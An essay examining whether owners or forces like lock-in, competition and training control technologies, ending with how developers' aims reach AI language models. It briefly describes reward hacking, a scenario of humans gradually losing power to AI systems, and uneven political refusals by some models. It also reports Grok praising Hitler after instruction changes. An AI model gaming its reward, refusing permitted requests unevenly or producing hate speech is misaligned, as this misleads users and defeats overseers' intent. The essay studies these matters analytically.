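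Bosch's case is difficult for the ownership view to explain. In Hayes's account, he opposed the Nazis but laid the basis for them to recruit the chemical industry. A chairman with different politics would have inherited the same plant and the same losses. The government's aims probably mattered more than the chairman's, because a government willing to import cheap oil would have had little reason to guarantee the price of Leuna's fuel.

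### Lock-in

"Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives a more exact account of how early events can limit later choices. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose that for half of them A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and for the other half these values are reversed. Each adopter of a technology also adds 1 to its value for everyone who adopts it later, perhaps because a popular machine is easier to get repaired.

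At first, people follow their own preferences. If A happens to get two ahead, someone who prefers B gets 10 from either and doesn't mind which he has. If A gets three ahead, he gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so he chooses A. People who prefer A choose it too, so the lead can only grow. Only the size of the lead matters, so with 503 adopters of A and 500 of B, someone who prefers B would get 511 from A and 510 from B, and would still choose A.

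If people who find the two technologies equally attractive overall follow their own preference, each new adopter raises or lowers the lead by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually, one technology gets three ahead and the market locks in. This takes only nine adopters on average, and either technology is equally likely to win.

Suppose that B's owner, or a government, then pays people to choose B. If A leads by three, paying just over 1 to the next person who prefers B cuts the lead to two and reopens the contest. If A leads by 300, that person wants just over 298. The payment needed falls by 1 with each new adopter of B, so cutting the lead to two takes 298 people and costs just over 298 + 297 + … + 1, or 44,551. This is the minimum cost, because it assumes that everyone who arrives prefers B, and anyone who prefers A wants another 4. Cutting the lead to two therefore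 costs more than forty thousand times as much when the lead is a hundred times larger.

Arthur's basic model has no owners who set prices, but if it had one, a discount of just over 2 at the start would win over people who prefer the other technology, and a few such sales could decide the market for good. The owner could do very little once the other technology had a lead of 300. So the model supports premise 2 for early owners and undermines it for late ones, without assuming that anyone is stubborn or irrational.

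Lock-in is not necessarily harmful. In this example, half the adopters get their second choice whichever technology wins. Arthur gave another example in which lock-in is harmful. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 20 after a hundred adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and 34 after a hundred. The first adopter sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone afterward, although they would eventually have done much better with B.

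#### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) that the layout survived for reasons that had little to do with typing speed. Christopher Latham Sholes had arranged the keys in the 1870s partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it soon repaid the cost of their retraining.

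Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found the Navy's study badly designed and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. A 1956 study for the US government had concluded that retraining was not worth the cost, and later research found at most a small advantage for the Dvorak layout. They also pointed out that early typewriter makers competed hard and that buyers tried other keyboards.

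They seem to be right about Dvorak, so QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse technologies. David's account of how typists and offices reinforced each other's choices could still be correct. Computer users can now change their layout in the settings for free, and hardly any do. That may be because the other layouts are no better, or because the investment that matters is the time people have spent learning QWERTY. If the second explanation is right, a keyboard maker who wanted to change the layout would have to persuade millions of people who don't work for him to relearn how to type.

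### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily control a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Arthur's model, people could have corrected a lead of three, but they didn't learn that the lead mattered until it reached 300.

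The dilemma applies to owners as much as to governments. An owner with excellent intentions may understand a technology's effects only after losing much of the power to redirect it. Collingridge discussed leaded petrol. By the time of the main debate, engines and refineries had been designed around it. But the dilemma does not excuse the companies, which had ignored warnings when the additive was new. It better fits the makers of chlorofluorocarbons, who had no such early warnings.

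Since nobody can foresee every effect, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they prove harmful. Early on, a well-meaning owner can avoid building one enormous plant where several small ones would do, or keep an older method in use as a fallback. This may cost the owner money, and a rival who doesn't take these precautions may grow faster.

### Mature systems that changed or declined

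The strongest evidence against a simple version of momentum is that large systems do decline. Sovacool and colleagues add three phases to Hughes's account of how systems grow. A mature system may adapt while its managers stay in control, other people may challenge that control, or the system may stagnate and shrink. In their account, these phases can overlap, and a challenge may end in renewal rather than decline.

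At the time of the First World War, almost every American town of more than 10,000 people had an electric streetcar. By then, unlicensed taxis called jitneys had begun to take passengers away, and some streetcar companies lost up to half their business. The companies used the law to put most of the jitneys out of business, but the car later did more lasting damage. In France, the railways' share of goods carried overland fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1920s to less than 40 per cent in the 1970s, while the roads' share rose from about 10 per cent to more than 50.

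These cases show that momentum can run out, but they don't show that owners had control. Streetcar owners wanted people to keep riding, but cars replaced streetcars, partly because customers preferred to drive.

British coal is a different case. Smog killed thousands of people in 1952, Parliament passed clean-air laws, and oil and gas replaced coal for many uses. Output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. But the state owned the mines from 1947 to 1994, and Margaret Thatcher's government, which came to power in 1979, was hostile to the industry's monopoly. For fifteen years, then, a large, mature system shrank while its owner wanted it to. This supports premise 2, although the government could also change the law and the electricity market, which few private owners can do.

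### Owners protecting their investments

A sceptic might say that momentum is only owners protecting their investments, and there is good evidence for this. Hughes found that Sperry could seldom persuade an established manufacturer to give up a product in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to set up a new company as well as invent the device. South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, is a recent example. The government began buying power from independent producers, many of them using wind or solar energy, and contracted for more than 5,000 megawatts from 77 projects. Sovacool and colleagues report that Eskom resisted by delaying the purchase agreements.

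Where this explanation is correct, premise 2 still holds, because the managers could change the technology but don't want to. The class-interest version of the ownership view even predicts their reluctance, since anyone in their position would have the same investment to protect.

Premise 2 fails only when the people in control want to change course and can't. This happened at IG Farben in 1938 and 1939. Spending on new plants, mostly for self-sufficiency and rearmament, threatened to use up the company's reserves, and its chairman, Hermann Schmitz, announced cuts. According to Hayes, the cuts fell well short because several heads of division cared more about expanding with state support than about the company's overall finances. These managers had their departments and careers to protect, and they had allies in the government. They were defending their interests, as the sceptic says, but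 they were not the owners, and they prevented Schmitz from making the full cuts he wanted.

Outside the company, a typist's skills and a suburban family's dependence on its car also add to a system's momentum, though they don't belong to its owner. An owner with enough money and determination can write off his own losses, but not those of the typist or the family.

### How much momentum AI has

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that believing technology drives history has real consequences, even if the belief is false. This is plausible for AI. If executives think nobody can stop it, they will spend money to avoid being left behind, and that spending will make it harder to stop.

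After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reported that their combined plans for capital spending were 77 per cent above the 410 billion dollars of 2025. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend 220 billion in 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan to between 195 and 205 billion. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centres are the main reason for the increase.

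A company can still cancel part of a plan before it has spent the money. Once a data centre is built, its owner is in much the same position as IG Farben at Leuna. The owner has an interest in keeping it busy even if they would not build it again, and may seek guaranteed orders from a government if revenue disappoints. AI companies that own few data centres can have the same interest, because they often sign long contracts to rent computing power. They can still stop for a short time. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

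Data centres create momentum towards using a great deal of computing power, but much less towards any particular use of it. The same chips can train a medical model or a system for making advertisements, just as the skills that produced ammonia could also produce petrol. Chips also age faster than dams. Large technology companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, so they soon have to decide whether to buy more. The buildings, power lines and trained engineers remain useful for longer, and are likely to make buying more seem natural.

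Individual models have much less momentum. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, available since May 2024, from the model choices in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The customers kept the owner from doing what it intended, at least for a while.

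In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. They were attached to GPT-4o, but one person's enjoyment of it hardly depended on how many others used it, and that kind of dependence is what drives Arthur's model. New users started with newer models and had no reason to want the old one. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying subscribers and made another model the default. OpenAI could also switch GPT-4o off because it ran on computers the company controlled, whereas a typewriter company could not have taken QWERTY machines out of people's offices.

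## Competition as a limit on what owners can choose

Competition can constrain a new owner from the first day, whereas momentum takes decades to build up. Even a company with no old investments to protect may have little choice about how it uses a technology, because rivals will take its customers if it chooses badly.

### How competition selects

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that intense military or economic competition determines which technologies and institutions prevail, whatever people intended. He calls this military-economic adaptationism. It explains technology's influence through competition, without treating technology as a force with a will of its own, as critics often accuse determinism of doing.

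Like any theory of selection, the argument that competition limits owners' choices relies on three conditions. Countries or firms have to differ in the technologies they use or in how they organise themselves around them. These differences have to affect who wins wars or customers. And what the winners do has to spread, either because winners grow and losers disappear or because others copy the winners. Competition can't favour one machine over another if everyone uses the same one, and it has little effect on companies that a government always rescues.

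None of the three conditions concerns anyone's aims. Suppose a hundred bakers in a city choose their ovens for various reasons, such as a cousin's advice or a liking for brass handles. If customers care mainly about price, then twenty years later most of the bakers still in business will have ovens that bake cheaply, including some who only liked the handles. Every baker chose freely and could truthfully give a reason, but those reasons wouldn't explain why nearly all the ovens are now of the same kind. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets can favour profitable firms in this way even if no owner tries to maximise profit.

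If Dafoe is right, determinists and constructionists may both be correct at different scales. A historian who studies one machine over five years will find people arguing about real alternatives, while one who compares many countries over two centuries may find that they all moved in the same direction. Owners would also have more freedom where competition is weak.

The choices that win a competition may benefit no one. In *AI Governance*, a later handbook chapter, Dafoe warns that a race for advanced AI can push developers to cut corners on safety. He thinks competition can erode anything people value, such as privacy or equality, if giving it up brings an advantage. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because global institutions could in principle govern such competition, but he expects rivalry between great powers to make governing it very hard.

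The theory is easy to misuse. If someone calls a technology "adaptive" just because it spread, no evidence could prove them wrong. A fair test has to establish which technology gives an advantage without looking at which one spread.

### Owners who want what competition rewards

Selection by elimination is slow, because countries rarely disappear and a large company can lose money for years. Dafoe therefore adds "vicarious selection", in which people work out what competition rewards and choose it before they suffer for choosing something else. For example, a general copies the army that has just defeated a neighbouring country's, or a board appoints a chief executive because she promises to catch up with a rival. An AI company that loosened its safety policy because its competitors had none would be another example.

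An owner may have adopted an aim because competition rewards it, which is another reason a match between the aim and the result is weak evidence for the ownership view.

Dafoe's example is the Meiji Restoration in Japan. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled since 1603, gave in, but many samurai wanted to drive the foreigners out. Two of the most hostile domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, learned how hard that would be when British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863 and a Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns in 1864. Both began buying Western weapons. In 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate in the emperor's name, and the government they formed westernised Japan far more thoroughly than the shogunate had. It introduced conscription, built railways,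 and in 1876 ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords, although most of its leaders were samurai themselves.

These leaders sincerely wanted a rich country with a strong army because they had seen what happened to countries without one. A leader who still hoped to expel the foreigners by force would probably not have lasted. But competition left Japan's leaders many choices. They modelled their navy on Britain's and their army first on France's and then on Prussia's. China faced the same Western powers and reformed more slowly, so foreign pressure alone can't explain what Japan did.

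#### Japan without foreign rivals

A popular story about an earlier period seems to show what owners can do when competition stops. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for over two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The story would fit Dafoe's theory well, because a government that has defeated its enemies at home and faces none abroad is free to prefer swords.

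Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reviews their findings. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons, including firearms. But officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked the warrior class, and they let villagers keep guns for shooting pests. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns for hunting in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

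Part of Perrin's account may still be right. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace alone would not have done so. Gunsmiths did keep making some guns, but in the 1850s many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks, which European armies had replaced around 1700. So it seems that without foreign rivals the shogunate could let military technology stagnate for two centuries. But it did not abolish the gun, which farmers had their own reasons to keep.

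### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how an owner's aims can determine what a firm does without determining what happens to the market. Two firms each decide whether to test a new product carefully or rush its release. The table gives one firm's earnings.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Firm is hasty** | 4 | 2 |

An owner who hurries earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also hurries. Economists call hurrying the dominant strategy because it earns more whatever the rival does. Two owners who care only about money will therefore both hurry and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful.

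Now suppose that one owner values caution for its own sake. If caution is worth less than 1 to her, she will still hurry. If it is worth more than 1, she will be careful whatever her rival does, so her intention determines how her firm behaves. But her rival, who cares only about money, now earns 4 instead of 2, while she earns 1. If each firm pays for its next product out of its earnings, he can spend four times as much as she can. Customers can buy her careful products until her firm goes out of business, but after that they can buy only hasty ones, just as if she had never cared.

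Careful owners can lose even if they start with most of the market. Suppose many firms meet in pairs at random, and their market shares grow in proportion to their earnings. If careful firms begin with 90 per cent of the market and no owner changes her mind, their share falls to about 46 per cent after seven rounds and 18 per cent after ten. Over the ten rounds, average earnings fall from 2.9 to about 2.2.

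This result depends on low earnings driving firms out of business. If a careful firm can survive on earnings of 1, its customers can keep buying carefully made products. If customers will pay extra for a tested product, the numbers in the table are wrong and there may be no conflict between caution and profit. People who say that competition leaves a company no choice are making a claim about these numbers and should have evidence for it.

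Changing the payoffs is also more reliable than changing the owners. A fine of more than 1 for haste makes every owner careful, including those who don't care. Even without a fine, the firms may restrain each other if they compete repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Each could promise to be careful until the other hurries, and to hurry in every round after that. A firm that breaks the promise gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by keeping the promise if there is always at least an even chance of another round.

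### Rivalry between states

If military competition drives technology, new technologies should spread faster when states have more reason to fear one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that established businesses often lobby governments to block technologies that threaten them, and that a government worried about other countries is more likely to refuse.

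They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Each of their more than 80,000 observations measures the growth in one technology's use per person in one country in one year. They measured rivalry indirectly, by how concentrated the world's power was in a few states, based on each state's share of population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. They expected more rivalry when power was spread more evenly, and found that wars and military disputes were more common at those times.

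When the concentration of power fell by one standard deviation from its average, the use of new technologies grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The link was also about a fifth stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy. That is what one would expect if states adopted technologies because they feared other states.

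The evidence has limits. Energy use and steel output depend partly on technology, although the result held when they were left out. Concentration changes slowly, so two centuries contain only a few rises and falls, and something else may have changed at the same times. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that predicting one trend from another doesn't prove cause and effect. Their main model also explains only about 9 per cent of the variation between observations, so domestic politics, money and owners could account for much of the rest.

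They add the case of Sweden's railways. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen obtained royal permission to build railways with private money in 1845 and again in 1847–48, but failed both times. For more than 25 years, Parliament had refused to pay for railways. Politicians had long known that railways could move troops, but defence seemed urgent once the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and Parliament soon approved large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

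Von Rosen had wanted railways all along, but he could not build them until a foreign war changed what the government wanted. Rivalry explains the timing better than the owner's aim. It explains less about the form the railways took, since the Swedes still had to decide that the state would build the main lines and private companies would build others. Milner and Solstad also measured how widely people used technologies, not who gained from them. Their evidence is strongest on whether and when a technology arrives, and an owner might still decide who benefits.

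### Owners with room to choose

Competition is often weaker than in the two-firm game. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that industries in which a few firms take most of the revenue adopt new technologies more slowly. Firms with market power can survive a costly choice.

The American telephone company AT&T could hold back the answering machine because it had no serious rival that could offer one first. Engineers at its Bell Laboratories developed magnetic recording and a working answering machine in the 1930s. According to the historian Mark Clark, managers kept such machines from customers because they feared that people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them. But AT&T could delay recording only on its own network. A German company developed tape recorders anyway, and American firms copied them after the Second World War.

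Competition may also allow several technologies to succeed. In "Historical Alternatives to Mass Production" (1985), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described districts such as Lyon, which made silk, and Solingen, which made cutlery. Small firms there used skilled workers and adaptable machines, and competed successfully for much of the nineteenth century without mass-producing identical goods. American and Japanese makers of automatic machine tools also took different approaches, and both found buyers. Where several designs can survive, an owner can choose among them. Lock-in can also protect a design that would otherwise lose to its competitors.

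#### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology, even a military one. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning bigger battleships, and each feared falling behind. By 1921 Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. That November, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships between them.

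The treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than sixteen inches. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to build any such ships for ten years, and in 1930 the three largest navies extended the pause to 1936.

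Each government would have liked a lead over the others, but all preferred equal restraint to a race that would be equally expensive for everyone. They could trust the agreement partly because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so a government that kept its promise would probably notice cheating before the cheat got far ahead. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed by building more of them until a second treaty limited those too. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the first treaty, and the limits on battleships lapsed two years later.

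Intentions mattered here. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed his country could not win an arms race against the much richer United States. He accepted 60 per cent of American strength over the objections of his naval adviser, Katō Kanji, who wanted 70. Officers who shared the adviser's view gained influence in the 1930s, and Japan left the treaty. If the minister had cut Japan's fleet alone, the other navies might have carried on building. Agreeing to the treaty gave him much more influence because it changed what all of them built.

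The number of rivals matters too. Milner and Solstad suggest that restraint is easier when a few states hold most of the power, citing studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Three navies could settle most of the Washington treaty between them, which would have been much harder for thirty.

### Losing influence while every system obeys

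*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument about competition much further. It contends that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society without any AI system seizing power, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. If it is right, premise 3 of the ownership view could be true of every AI system even if premise 4 were false.

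They begin with why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them.

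AI could remove that dependence by doing most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that kept human staff, or insisted on close human oversight, would fall behind those that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend and nothing to gain by striking. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and might also use AI to influence what they believed. Companies could use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that helped them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to lose their place to those who don't, as the careful owner does in the game.

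In a milder version of this future, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse version, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems even if every system obeys its owner, because the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. An owner who insisted on understanding every investment would lose to one who let the system decide. Such an owner could still give any order, but most orders would ruin the business. One objection is that owners of obedient systems would keep their influence, so the only danger is extreme inequality, which Kulveit and colleagues also discuss. Their argument is plausible where competition is intense, but an owner under little competitive pressure could keep making decisions and might have enormous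 power over everyone else.

#### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out much of how societies respond to threatening technology. He thinks they remain technologically determinist because the feedback they describe always makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret AI in different ways, form movements for and against it, and react when they feel it threatens their freedom. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt it at different speeds. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the AI arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might then be self-defeating, like those Merton described.

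This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they say much more about why that might fail than about how it might succeed. But Jedlička's own examples are mixed. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that failed unrest might strengthen those in power.

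Resistance changes the outcome when it changes the payoffs, as the fine does in the game. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. They won limits on its use in scriptwriting. Because the major studios bargained together, no signatory had to fear that another would gain by ignoring the limits. The agreement did not bind studios abroad.

Jedlička expects differences between countries to last, and thinks the European Union may be better placed than others to cushion job losses. Dafoe's theory suggests that whether they last depends on how much a country loses by being slower. A government may be able to protect its translators' jobs for decades if the only result is more expensive books. It will find it much harder to keep people in its air defences if a hostile neighbour has removed them from its own and can react faster as a result.

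## How far AI developers' intentions reach into their models

Premise 3 of the ownership view concerns the risk that an owner's machines do something he never chose. This is separate from competition, which can defeat an owner even when his machines work exactly as he wishes. The risk of unintended behavior is small with a loom or a television transmitter. It is larger with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models instead of programming them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores better on some measure, and nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to predict everything the model will do.

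### Four routes from aim to behaviour

A developer's influence begins with choosing the training data. A new model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. No one can read it all, so the model also picks up the aims of the people who wrote it.

Chinese state media are a well-documented example. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open collection of training text matched news scripted or curated by the state. The researchers then gave Meta's model Llama 2 extra training on such news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had had no effect. According to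 *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026), after 64,000 documents the model described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy.

A developer who adds such documents on purpose can evidently get the slant he wants, which supports premise 3, but one who fails to filter them out may get Beijing's slant without wanting it. Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, whose training data are secret. But these models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, so they had probably been trained on some of it.

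Several developers also publish a statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its statement the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Such a document affects a model's behavior only once the developer uses it in training, for example by having one model judge which of two answers fits the document better and then training another model to produce answers of that kind. It also gives outsiders a record of what the developer said it was aiming for before the results were known.

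After a model has learned from a large body of data, the developer trains it to behave as intended, a stage called post-training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2022, people preferred the answers of a post-trained model to those of one more than a hundred times its size that had not been post-trained. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. If an answer can score well without being what the developer wants, training will encourage that too, a problem known as reward hacking.

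Finally, the developer can give a finished model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before each user's message. Changing them takes minutes and needs no retraining. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt, so the developer shares this influence with its customers.

### Political slant by company and country

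If developers' aims shape their models, the models should differ in ways that match who made them. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* by asking 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, most of them politicians or soldiers. They questioned each model in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported.

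Many earlier researchers had given models political questionnaires. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that forcing a model to choose from fixed answers is unlike the way people normally use one. Buyl and colleagues avoided this problem by first asking a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, without mentioning politics. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also labelled each person with political themes, such as equality or the free market, and averaged the scores for each theme.

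The models' scores differed most along a scale running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably, while the two models built for Arabic speakers were at the conservative end. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

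American companies' models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, although Musk has feuded publicly with OpenAI's leaders for years, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The difference between Gemini and Grok seems to support the ownership view, but an explanation based on the owners' politics would also have to account for the similarities between rival companies' models.

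Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than that of Alibaba, another Chinese company. Buyl and colleagues suggest this may be because Baidu was selling mainly to Chinese users, while Alibaba wanted to do well in international rankings. If so, the difference reflects the companies' commercial interests rather than anyone's political intentions.

#### Intention or training data

The study cannot separate a developer's intentions from the text its model learned from. A model's answers shifted with the language of the question, although its owner stayed the same, and the differences between regions largely matched the differences between their languages. A Russian company that wanted a neutral model might still get one with a Russian slant because so much of its training text was in Russian. Local law could have the same effect. Buyl and colleagues think design choices matter as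 well as language, but they did not try to identify the causes, because most of the companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

The method also has a model judge its own writing, so a score reflects any slant in both the description and the judgement. The models date from late 2024. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *New research*) that each effect may be fairly small, but that the effects could add up because so many people use these systems.

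Comparing models from the same company would help, because it keeps the owner constant. Tunguz (2026), an investor summarising a test of 25 models by *The Economist*, reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave very different answers to a survey of values, and that one of them nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. This evidence is second-hand and comes from the kind of questionnaire that Rozado distrusts. If it is right, though, how a particular model was made is a better guide to its values than who owns it.

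#### Refusals and flattery of the user's politics

Some models may have less of a political slant than these tests suggest. Researchers trained two models to take known political positions, compared off-the-shelf models with them, and scored refusals separately from slanted answers. They found that the off-the-shelf models often avoided ideological questions instead of favouring one side. A developer that wants to stay out of politics may therefore succeed, at least by making its model decline to answer.

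But refusing can itself favour one side. Osmonbekov describes tests in which the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of political leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries, although every request came from Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. Anthropic is very unlikely to have wanted to protect Xi, particularly as it advertises its efforts to make Claude even-handed. Two of Google's models also differed, with Gemini 3 Flash refusing no political requests and Gemini 3 Pro refusing several, often citing foreign laws against insulting a king.

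Users also influence a model's political slant. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study adjusted what they wrote to suit the user's politics. An owner who wanted to spread one set of opinions would have to train this tendency out first, and might lose customers who like it.

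### Grok

Grok is a better test of an owner's influence than a comparison between companies, because Musk says publicly what he wants from it and xAI often changes its instructions. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station, reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning" and that the answer then became "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns. The first three premises hold here, because Musk had an aim, he could act on it, and the chatbot produced the answer he wanted.

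Musk had less success across a wider range of questions. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from a research institute at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. This method measures the effect of the instructions about as well as an outsider can. According to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk can hardly have wanted that leftward shift, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke".

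The instructions also had much worse effects. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI had told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. On 8 July Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and said that its intent was to provide "helpful and truthful responses" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

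Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. xAI tested different versions of the instructions and concluded that these lines led Grok to repeat extreme views, including hate speech, from the posts it was answering.

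xAI's explanation that the effect was unintended is plausible, though it comes from the company at fault. Musk's aims are still relevant, because someone at xAI deliberately told the chatbot to be willing to offend, even if the result went far beyond what the company says it meant. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying model. This is only partly convincing, because a different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler.

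A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions, even when they had not mentioned him. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that outside developers suspected fine-tuning or hidden instructions, and that xAI removed the behaviour by changing the system prompt. xAI said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for its maker's views. If that is true, the owner's opinions reached the answers without anyone directing the model to use them. The ownership view predicts this outcome, but not by this mechanism.

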